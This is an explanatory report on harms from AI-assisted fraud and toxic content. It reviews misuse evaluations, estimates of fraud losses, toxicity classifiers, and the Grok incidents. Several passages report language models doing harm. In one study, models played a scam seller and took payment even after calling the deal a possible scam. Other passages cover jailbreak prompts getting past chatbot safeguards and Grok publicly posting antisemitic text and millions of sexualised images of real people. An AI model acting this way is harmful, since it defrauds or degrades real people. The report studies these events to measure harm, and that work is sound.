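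To carry out a telephone scam, an automated system must also speak in real time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played company employees and took calls from an automated system that tried to obtain confidential information. The researchers gave successive groups stronger warnings about what callers might want. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people hear synthetic voices, describes the system's success rates in that experiment as substantial. However, the information was fictitious, so the volunteers had less reason to protect it than real employees would.

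### What models tell people who want to commit fraud

The trials described so far tested the effect of having a model do part of the fraudster's work. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much useful help a model gives someone planning a crime. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of twelve requests. Each sequence followed a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft from planning to expansion.

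They put these requests to 14 models in many combinations, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response on a six-point scale for how easily a criminal could act on it. Refusals scored 1, generic information 2, customised drafts that still needed work 3, and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves.

By this measure, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, which made them of no practical use. About 6% were drafts that needed work, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. The sample included two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed, and these produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, had the highest predicted score of any model when requests did not reveal a criminal purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had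 the lowest. Safeguards therefore seem to have affected the scores more than ability did.

The 88.5% figure is an average over requests that the researchers chose, and half of the series stated a criminal purpose openly. A real offender can word requests more carefully, drop the models that refuse and keep the one that helps. Mai and colleagues tried only simple ways around safeguards and say that more determined attempts would probably get more help. They also used fixed requests, so the simulated criminal never followed up on a promising answer.

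The study also did not measure uplift directly. The researchers separately scored whether responses gave more than an ordinary web search would, and 67.5% did not. But the scores relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find, and nobody attempted the same tasks with a search engine alone.

### Advice and labour

Mai and colleagues, who mostly measured advice and materials for a crime, found that models rarely gave fraudsters anything useful. This is compatible with another study's finding that models deceived people as well as experts did, because the email and conversation trials measured labour and persuasion. In those trials, the researchers already knew how to run the scam, and the model wrote to the targets.

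Similarly, criminal syndicates already know how to run a romance scam and gain little from a chatbot's advice, but its drafts and translations save them time. A beginner with no accomplices might gain more from advice, but the British results suggest that most models with safeguards would offer little unless the beginner worked hard to get around those safeguards.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested directly whether language models can do a scammer's work. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, asked ten models to play a seller who offers free furniture online and collects a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. Squire gave ordinary instructions and made no attempt to break the models' safeguards. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61%), at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

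The buyers were also language models, instructed to want the furniture and to pay a delivery fee under certain conditions. The 61% therefore can't predict how many people would fall for the scam, and the cost leaves out the work of finding real buyers and running accounts. The experiment does show that most of the models tested will carry out the scam, since eight of the ten played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment only on delivery, which removed the fraud. In 133 conversations, the seller model described the arrangement as a possible scam and still accepted the money.

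Of these studies, only Squire's used models from late 2026. The student trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and the survey of workers also used GPT-4o. The Braunschweig models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest in the British study from 2025. Current models probably write better phishing than the small ones in Braunschweig, where the researcher's 24.2% suggests how much they could improve. It's harder to guess how the British scores would change, because Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for newer or larger models to give more help. More capable models could give better answers, but their developers could also train them to refuse more reliably.

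The persuasive effects measured in these experiments may also fade as more criminals use language models. The volunteers received one AI-written email or talked to one AI friend, often for the first time. People who get such messages every week may learn to distrust them, or may have less attention and money left for the next scammer. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that automated romance fraud still needs considerable human review. Some forum members complained that the market was saturated and argued that contact with a real person was now worth more.

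## How much money is lost to AI-assisted fraud

Experiments on AI-written scams have mostly measured clicks, so estimates of the money lost have to rely on what victims report. American sources support three estimates of losses to AI-assisted fraud in 2025: about $0.9 billion from complaints to the FBI, $6.3 billion after adjusting for victims who never complained, and about $8 billion from a national survey. None of them measures attributable harm, the losses that would not have happened without AI.

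### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from the public and businesses through a website. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. A new label, "AI Related", applies to 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) and $893 million of the losses (about 4%).

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI total, from only 4,356 complaints averaging about $145,000 each. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, is next at $30 million, followed by fake technical support and romance scams at about $19 million each. A change in how investment victims describe their cases could therefore affect the AI total more than a real change in every other kind of fraud.

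The FBI also breaks the AI complaints down by crime type, but the breakdown adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. It leaves out about 40% of the complaints and 11% of the money, and the FBI doesn't explain why. The FBI's main table of crime types has a similar gap, covering 768,452 of just over a million complaints, so some complaints may have no published type. That explanation fits the AI complaints badly, because the FBI's rules let staff add the AI label only after choosing a crime type.

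Another possibility is that the FBI drew its tables from the database at different times. It warns that its statistics describe one moment and may change. The report gives two totals for AI complaints that also involve cryptocurrency, 7,623 with losses of $659 million and 8,712 with losses of $742 million. The lower figures appear next to the incomplete breakdown, which suggests that the breakdown covers fewer complaints. The missing money is too small to change the overall picture, but it slightly changes the share of losses due to each type of fraud. Investment fraud is 71% of the $893 million total and 79% of the $799 million in the breakdown.

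### What the AI label misses and what it wrongly includes

A complaint gets the label if it mentions AI at all, so the label depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention rather than on what offenders did.

Most victims have no way to notice that a fraudster used AI. The study of malicious email by Columbia University and Barracuda estimated that AI had written 14% of the emails in which fraudsters posed as business contacts in April 2025. Yet only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, or 0.5%, mention AI. If AI-written emails had caused 14% of the losses from this type of fraud, AI-related losses would be about $427 million instead of $30 million. The comparison is rough because Barracuda's sample included only emails its systems had caught, and some of these frauds start from a hacked account instead of a persuasive email.

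The gap could be much larger for investment scams. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, eight times its figure for all AI-related crime. It says this fraud comes largely from the Southeast Asian scam industry. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from that industry about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day. If they were typical, a language model had some part in most of the $7.2 billion, but that part may have been as small as correcting a worker's English. A looser definition of "AI-assisted" therefore gives a larger total, but one that is less useful for judging what AI changed.

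The FBI argues that victims often don't notice when scammers use AI. As evidence, it cites investment losses of $632 million with a reported link to AI, compared with more than $8 billion in total investment losses. This gap alone is weak evidence, since it would also exist if most investment scammers did not use AI. The evidence from emails and insiders is stronger because it doesn't depend on what victims noticed.

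Other errors make the AI figure too high. A victim who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" would probably mention AI, even if people had written every message and the bot did not exist. The FBI does not publish the number of such complaints, but they could inflate the figure a great deal because investment fraud dominates the AI total. The label also appears on 63 complaints about copyright and counterfeiting, which account for $10 million, or 38% of all losses of that type. Some of these may come from people who accuse an AI product of copying their work, which would not be fraud committed with AI.

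Another part of the $893 million involves AI other than language models. The FBI describes fake videos of celebrities recommending investments, job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, and callers who clone a relative's voice and pretend to be in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress" calls. A language model may have written the script for some of them, but victims were deceived by the cloned voice. The FBI doesn't separate text from voice and video.

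Journalists have mostly noticed the errors that would make the figure too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), for example, called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for all fraud in which AI played any part, because so many victims can't tell that AI was used. It isn't established for fraud that involved a language model, still less for fraud that succeeded because of one.

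### Multiplying for unreported losses

Many victims never contact the FBI, so its totals understate what people lose. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that updated it in July, corrects for this with a single multiplier. It assumes that victims report 14% of losses, and 1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1:

$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes

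$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion for those related to AI

The second sum is part of the first, because the FBI's AI complaints are among its million complaints. The federation's tables don't add the two together, but its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which readers could easily take to mean a total of $154.5 billion.

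The press release also gives an average loss of $1,009 per household, which does not match $148.2 billion. Divided among the 133 million households in the federation's tables, that total is about $1,117 each. The $1,009 comes from a smaller total of $134 billion, which covers only losses that the FBI could assign to a state or the District of Columbia. The $148.2 billion also includes complaints from abroad. According to the FBI, those account for almost $1.6 billion before multiplication, so people in other countries lost more than $11 billion of what "Americans lost".

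The 14% comes from a government survey about fraud in 2017. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, used the survey to estimate that 3 million adults, or 1.25%, had been victims of at least one of seven types of personal fraud in a year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which ran the survey, found that the victims had lost a little over $3.2 billion in total and that about 14% of them had told the police.

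That last figure allows a check on the multiplier. The FBI received complaints about just over $1.4 billion in losses in 2017. Multiplying this by 7.1 gives about $10 billion, three times what the survey found. The two sources don't cover the same crimes, since the FBI's figure includes business losses and the survey's does not. Surveys also miss some fraud because victims forget it or don't disclose it. Even so, the method needs a better defence than it has received, because its result is three times the figure in its own source.

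One likely cause is that the 14% is the share of incidents that are reported, while the Consumer Federation of America applies it to dollars. Someone who loses $50,000 has more reason to contact the police than someone who loses $50. If people report large losses more often, the reported share of the money is higher than the reported share of incidents, and the multiplier should be lower. The federation acknowledges the problem in its original March edition, but says there is no national estimate of the share of dollars reported.

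It nevertheless calls its result a lower bound. The reporting rates it collected from other sources range from 2.6% to 43%, depending on who the victims were and which authorities were included. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam said they had contacted law enforcement. That rate would lower the total to $80 billion and the AI portion to $3.4 billion. However, using it treats every police report as a complaint to the FBI, which biases these figures downward because many victims go only to their local police. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' fraud reports, estimated that Americans over 60 lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, based on $2.4 billion in reported losses.

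### A survey of the public

A survey can avoid the multiplier by asking a random sample of people whether they lost money. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with a group called the Stop Scams Alliance, 5,173 American adults answered questions early in 2026 about the previous year. About 6% said that a scammer had deceived them into losing money. Gallup multiplied the more exact share, 5.8%, by the number of adults and by the average loss:

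0.058 × 267 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

The average loss is the weak part of this calculation. The median loss was $500, and half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000, but a few lost tens of thousands, which largely determine the average. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The true total could also be higher for reasons the interval doesn't cover, since Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household and some people don't know that they are victims. When the FBI warned 3,780 people in 2025 that they were caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% had not realised it.

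Gallup found that victims had reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, close to the federation's 14%. But the rate rose with the amount lost, from 3% for scams under $125 to 11% for those between $125 and $1,999 and 20% for those of $2,000 or more. Since the largest quarter of scams accounts for most of the money, the share of money lost that was reported must be closer to 20% than to 13%. Twenty percent of $68 billion is $13.6 billion, fairly close to the $16 billion in losses that the FTC recorded for its 2025 financial year.

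These results suggest that 7.1 is too high. A 20% reporting rate implies a multiplier of 5. Gallup surveyed only individuals, so the comparable FBI total excludes business email compromise. Dividing Gallup's $68 billion by that total gives a multiplier of 3.8. Multipliers of 4 to 5 would put AI-related losses at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion instead of $6.3 billion. These estimates still depend on the untested assumption that victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as other fraud victims do.

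Gallup also asked 472 people who had experienced a scam, or lived with someone who had, whether it involved AI or a deepfake (a fake video or recording of a real person). Twelve percent said yes. Like the FBI's figure, this one depends on what people noticed. It is several times higher than the 2% of FBI complaints that mention AI, possibly because Gallup asked everyone directly.

The sponsors of these estimates have their own interests. Banks, telephone companies and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped fund Gallup's study, and the Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta over scam advertisements. Neither fact shows that a figure is wrong, and Gallup and the federation both publish enough of their methods for others to check the arithmetic.

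### The range for 2025

| Estimate of AI-assisted losses | Calculation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | FBI complaints that mention AI | Every mention means that an offender used AI, and nobody else lost money to AI-assisted fraud |
| $6.3 billion | $893 million × 7.1 | Victims report 14% of the money they lose, whether or not AI was involved |
| About $8 billion | 12% of Gallup's $68 billion | Victims can recognise AI, and scams with AI cost as much on average as others |

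The last row assumes that AI scams cost the same on average as other scams, which is doubtful. In the FBI's data, complaints that mention AI average about $39,900 in losses, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. If AI scams in Gallup's survey were also about twice as costly as the rest, they would account for about 21% of the $68 billion, or roughly $14.5 billion. Keeping the 12% share but replacing the $68 billion with Gallup's confidence interval gives a range of $4 billion to $14 billion.

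Americans seem to have lost several billion dollars in 2025 to scams in which they noticed some form of AI. They may have lost several times as much to scams in which AI played a part unnoticed, since scam compounds use chatbots routinely. The similarity of the $6.3 billion and $8 billion figures is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both depend on victims noticing AI and they count different crimes. The FBI's data include business losses and hacking, while Gallup's include offline scams.

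### Whether AI has raised losses

Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing, which include deceptive emails, texts and calls, fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. AI could have caused this pattern by making fraudulent messages more persuasive, and the trials in which tailored emails drew more clicks make that explanation plausible.

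The rise in reported phishing losses could also come from changes in who complains or in how the FBI sorts complaints. People over 60 filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023 (1% of the total) and 48,064 in 2025 (25%). Better-written messages don't easily explain this seventeenfold rise, because they would have reached younger people too. The growth in older complainants doesn't fully explain the higher losses, since the average loss rose from $52 to $967 among everyone else, and only from about $1,175 to $1,600 among the over-60s. The FBI also assigns each complaint a single crime type, and may count a phishing email that leads to a diverted payment as business email compromise. Phishing makes up only 1% of all losses, so a modest shift in how the FBI classifies complaints could change the phishing total substantially.

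Only 803 of the phishing complaints in 2025 mention AI, with losses of $10 million. That is about 5% of the increase in phishing losses since 2023, though victims may not have noticed the use of AI in many of the other cases.

Losses from other crimes give conflicting signals:

| Reported losses, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 19 | 70 | 216 | more than 11 times as high |
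| Business email compromise | 2,947 | 2,770 | 3,047 | +3% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 653 | 672 | 929 | +42% |
| Investment fraud | 4,570 | 6,571 | 8,649 | +89% |
| Government impersonation | 394 | 406 | 798 | +102% |
| All complaints | about 12,500 | about 16,600 | 20,877 | +67% |

Losses from business email compromise barely grew, though they should have grown quickly if better writing were driving losses, because this type of fraud depends on a convincing email. But companies may have improved their checks on payments during the same years, in which case AI could have kept losses from falling. Different rows of the table can be used to support different theories about AI.

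The longer record shows why even the total can't settle the matter. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and by 2025 losses had reached $20.9 billion. To estimate what AI added, one has to decide what would have happened without it:

| Assumption about 2023–2025 without chatbots | Expected losses in 2025 | Losses attributed to AI |
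|---|---|---|
| Losses stay at the 2022 level | $10.3 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Losses keep rising by the same dollar amount each year as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Losses keep rising by the same percentage each year as in 2020–2022 | about $40 billion | about −$19 billion |

The last row would mean that chatbots had nearly halved fraud, which is implausible. The rapid growth before 2022 had other causes, and no one knows how long they would have lasted. Cryptocurrency may be one of those causes, since it now features in more than half of reported losses. All three rows also include the effects of every other change since 2022, and the FBI's complaint data have no comparison group that would isolate the effect of AI.

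### Who bears the losses

Individual victims bear much of the loss. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered nothing. In about half, the victim had sent the money personally, most often through a payment app.

The authorities can sometimes stop a transfer if they hear of it quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves were trying to take. That is more than half the money in those cases, but only about 3% of all reported losses. Most victims never start this process. Banks knew of about 55% of the scams in the survey, while federal law enforcement knew of just 7%. Among people who told no one, 75% thought a report wouldn't get their money back, and 58% didn't know where to send one.

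People over 60 reported more losses to the FBI than any other age group, at $7.7 billion, or more than a third of the total. They also reported 39% of the losses related to AI. Gallup found similar rates of victimisation in all age groups, so older people probably report larger losses because they have more savings to lose, are more likely to complain, or both.

A dollar total also understates the harm to poorer victims. Adults with lower incomes were somewhat more likely than others to report being scammed. Among affected households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship, compared with 46% of all affected households. One woman in her sixties told Gallup that the $100 she lost could have paid for food or a month's petrol, and that her family already relied on food pantries. In a national total, one investor's $500,000 loss would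 count five thousand times as much as hers.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents from affected households said the scam had also damaged their mental health or wellbeing. In 2025, while warning victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, the FBI referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

Gallup's $68 billion figure excludes losses to businesses and public bodies. In 2025, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. Its bank was able to recall the money only because the FBI had already flagged the account in an earlier case; otherwise, the city's taxpayers would have faced the loss.

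Some companies can profit from fraud against their users. The Consumer Federation of America cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta says the true share was lower but has not published its own figure.

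## Toxic and abusive content

Harm from abusive text is harder to measure than losses from fraud, because it has no unit like money and people disagree about which texts are abusive. Researchers therefore rely on toxicity scores, which are an automatic classifier's estimates of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. These scores are useful for comparing models in a laboratory, but most of the evidence of harm to people comes from other sources, especially the chatbot Grok's public posts in 2025 and 2026.

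### How a classifier scores toxicity

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects thousands of comments, pays people to rate their toxicity and trains a model to predict the ratings from the text. The classifier then scores any new comment from 0 to 1. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

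A comment that Jigsaw's classifier scores 0.7 for toxicity can have much less than a 70% chance of being toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treat the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw calibrated them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and in most places far fewer are. Suppose the scores are exactly right for that balanced collection. Comments that score 0.7 are then 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds that such a comment is toxic are 2.3 × 5/95, or a probability of about 11%.

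The Perspective classifier is also less reliable on text from language models than on text from people. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 passages of each kind by hand. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for human-written web pages, but only 0.65 for passages by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

### Why the number of samples matters

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless reply nine times and a toxic one the tenth. To allow for this, Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, gave models the first half of each and had them continue it 25 times. They then calculated two measures, which later researchers adopted:

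- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

Both describe a model's worst behaviour, not its usual behaviour. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.80, the maximum is 0.80 but the average is only 0.08. Both measures also rise with the number of samples. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 is:

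1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

If 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, the chance of seeing at least one toxic output is 9.6% with 10 samples and 4.9% with 5. Among later tests, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which covers several languages, takes 10 samples per prompt, and the widely used HELM leaderboard takes 5. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a web page that republishes HELM's results, warns that they are not directly comparable with those from the original test. A model could seem much safer on one test than on another just because the test takes fewer samples.

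In 2020, GPT-3 had a toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples, of 0.50 on harmless prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, about 2.7% of individual continuations would be toxic, and the share would be higher if some prompts were much riskier than others. These results are dated, because GPT-3 had not yet had the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse. They still show that a model can produce abuse nobody asked for, and that banning words does little to stop it. When Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of slurs and swearwords, GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 0.23.

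### What classifiers get wrong

Perspective scores a short text by itself, with no information about who wrote it, who it was addressed to or what it replied to. It therefore tends to flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, and minority members who use a slur for themselves. It also misses hatred that depends on background knowledge and contains no rude words. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service reads only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation.

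Perspective makes more errors on text by or about some groups, and in some languages. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective flags African-American English too often, and one found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused these errors, because Jigsaw did not document the rating process. Developers who filter training data with such a classifier remove a disproportionate amount of text in the dialects it misjudges, which may help explain why models treat speakers of those dialects differently.

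People disagree about toxicity too, especially when it is subtle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of mostly implicit insults on which human raters reached only moderate agreement. Using language models as raters replaces this disagreement with a consistent bias. In one comparison the paper cites, some models labelled too little text as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much, probably because their safety training made them cautious.

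Many tests also allow only one label for each text. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who hates a neighbour and wants to hurt him without getting caught. The message is hateful, threatens physical harm and involves deception, but a test with one label per message would mark a detector wrong for naming the other two. Kou and colleagues had ten experts assign every label that applied, from a list of 15, to 15,063 prompts and replies. Majority votes produced 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per text. A detector that had done well with single labels did worse on the fuller ones, with an average precision of 0.45 (where 1 is perfect) against 0.50 for the researchers' own system. Both scores are low, so even the better detector is still imprecise.

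### The end of Perspective and a newer test

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times without announcing every change. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, when researchers rescored GPT-3's old continuations with a later version, expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring also left 49% fewer prompts labelled toxic and changed the order of the 37 models on HELM's toxicity leaderboard. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken a change in the classifier for progress in the models.

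Nobody will be able to repeat these checks after 31 December 2026, the last day of service given in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but they found no replacement with both identified versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, a free alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's ratings and reflects its concept of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name researchers use to call it.

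Some newer tests examine what models produce when their safeguards fail, rather than how often the safeguards fail. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models and sorted them into 15 categories, including hate, harassment and fraud. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how severe and usable its texts were. Overall scores ran from 0.40 to about 0.70, and every model produced some harmful text in every category. Scores for a single model varied even more across categories. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.91 for financial scams but 0.47 for text that dehumanises people.

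The paper concludes that harmfulness grows with a model's general ability, but its evidence for this is weak. The correlation was 0.35, and one that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real link. The paper has stronger evidence that more capable models covered a wider range of harmful topics (a correlation of 0.55, which would arise by chance 1.8% of the time).

Half of each harmfulness score comes from comparisons in which another model picks the worse of two texts. That half would barely change if every model became less harmful by the same amount, so the scores are useful for ranking models but not for judging whether the field is improving. Ma and colleagues also set out to elicit harmful text, so their results don't measure how often ordinary users receive it.

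### Toxic requests in chat logs

Published conversations give some idea of what people actually ask for. Three large collections have been scored with OpenAI's moderation classifier:

| Collection | Period | Who took part | Users' messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | Anonymous users of free access to ChatGPT | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | People trying out and comparing 25 models | 3.08% | 4.12% |
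| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | People who published links to their chats | 2.9% | 3.2% |

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed analysis and covers about a million conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and a second classifier on the messages. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged, they judged most of them toxic, so the higher figure may be more accurate by their standard.

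That standard is broad. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5% were sexual. The rest, which would include hate, harassment and violence, made up about 0.7% of all messages. Writing help was by far the most common use of WildChat, so many of the sexual requests were probably for fiction, which may break a company's rules but isn't misuse.

None of the three groups represents chatbot users in general. WildChat needed no account, which would attract people with something to hide. The LMSYS site let visitors compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) finds that visitors often began with hostile or explicit prompts as a test. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that 5% of conversations contained at least one flagged message, and that the true share is probably higher because the classifier misses many harmful messages. The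 3.08% in the table comes from only 1,000 examples that Zhao and colleagues sampled from the collection.

ShareChat, by contrast, probably understates toxic use, since few people publish a link to a conversation that embarrasses them. It is the only one of the three datasets with recent data and chatbots from several companies. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies, the highest rate of the five chatbots, and 2.9% of ChatGPT's. On every chatbot, users who wrote more toxic messages received more toxic replies. ShareChat's lower overall rate doesn't establish that toxic requests have become rarer, because the users, and possibly the classifier, were different.

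Safeguards improved over the period WildChat covers. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged ChatGPT's replies more often than users' messages. After OpenAI updated its models that June, the rate for replies fell sharply and stayed below the rate for users' messages. Users could still get around the safeguards with popular prompts copied from the internet, which produced a toxic reply in between 16% and 71% of attempts, depending on the wording.

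### Grok's antisemitic posts

Most toxic replies stay in a private chat, but Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, also answers people in public. On 8 July 2025, its account praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by the users it was answering.

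A language model wrote these posts, and people other than the requester read them, so they are clearer evidence of exposure than anything in the chat logs. They were mostly a malfunction. Some users provoked Grok on purpose, but xAI had loosened its instructions and published its replies automatically. xAI said the fault lay outside the underlying model. If so, a toxicity test on that model could have given good results just before and just after the incident, because such tests don't examine the instructions a company adds later.

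### Sexualised images of real people

Grok caused a much larger scandal six months later, this time with an image generator. The language model accepted requests in ordinary words, such as to show the woman in a photograph wearing a bikini. The image generator altered the picture, and Grok's account posted it publicly, often in reply to the woman herself.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traced the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Several groups estimated how many were sexual.

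The *New York Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with the help of AI. It counted people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), by the research group AI Forensics, looked for people in minimal clothing, starting a few days before the surge.

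| Estimate | Images examined | Share sexualised | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% (men, women and children) | 3.0 million in eleven days |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% (minimal clothing) | None |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from their definitions. The CCDH's sample was large enough to keep the sampling error in its total to about 1%, but other methods gave figures much further apart. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. The detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexual image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, whereas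 the CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and counted only images that it observed and judged non-consensual.

The largest gap in the main estimates is that they do not measure consent. The CCDH did not assess it, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and the *Times* total covers all sexualised images of women. Some of the pictures may show invented people or users who asked for edits of themselves. Headlines such as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) therefore overstate the data, because a deepfake depicts a real person. Many real people were certainly victims, however. The *Times* found both celebrities and apparently ordinary users among the women, and some objected publicly on X.

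The figures for children also need care. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for errors in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which turns a central estimate into a minimum and treats the CCDH's broad definition as a legal one. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. This figure doesn't measure how many of those images were sexual.

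Despite these uncertainties, the product's effect is unusually clear. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexual, which is very unlikely, the *Times* estimate would still mean an almost sixfold increase within days. The number of images fell significantly after 8 January, when X limited the feature to paying users. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed but reached far fewer people. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

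### How X and regulators responded

In mid-January, X stopped its public Grok account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok continued to make sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects did not consent.

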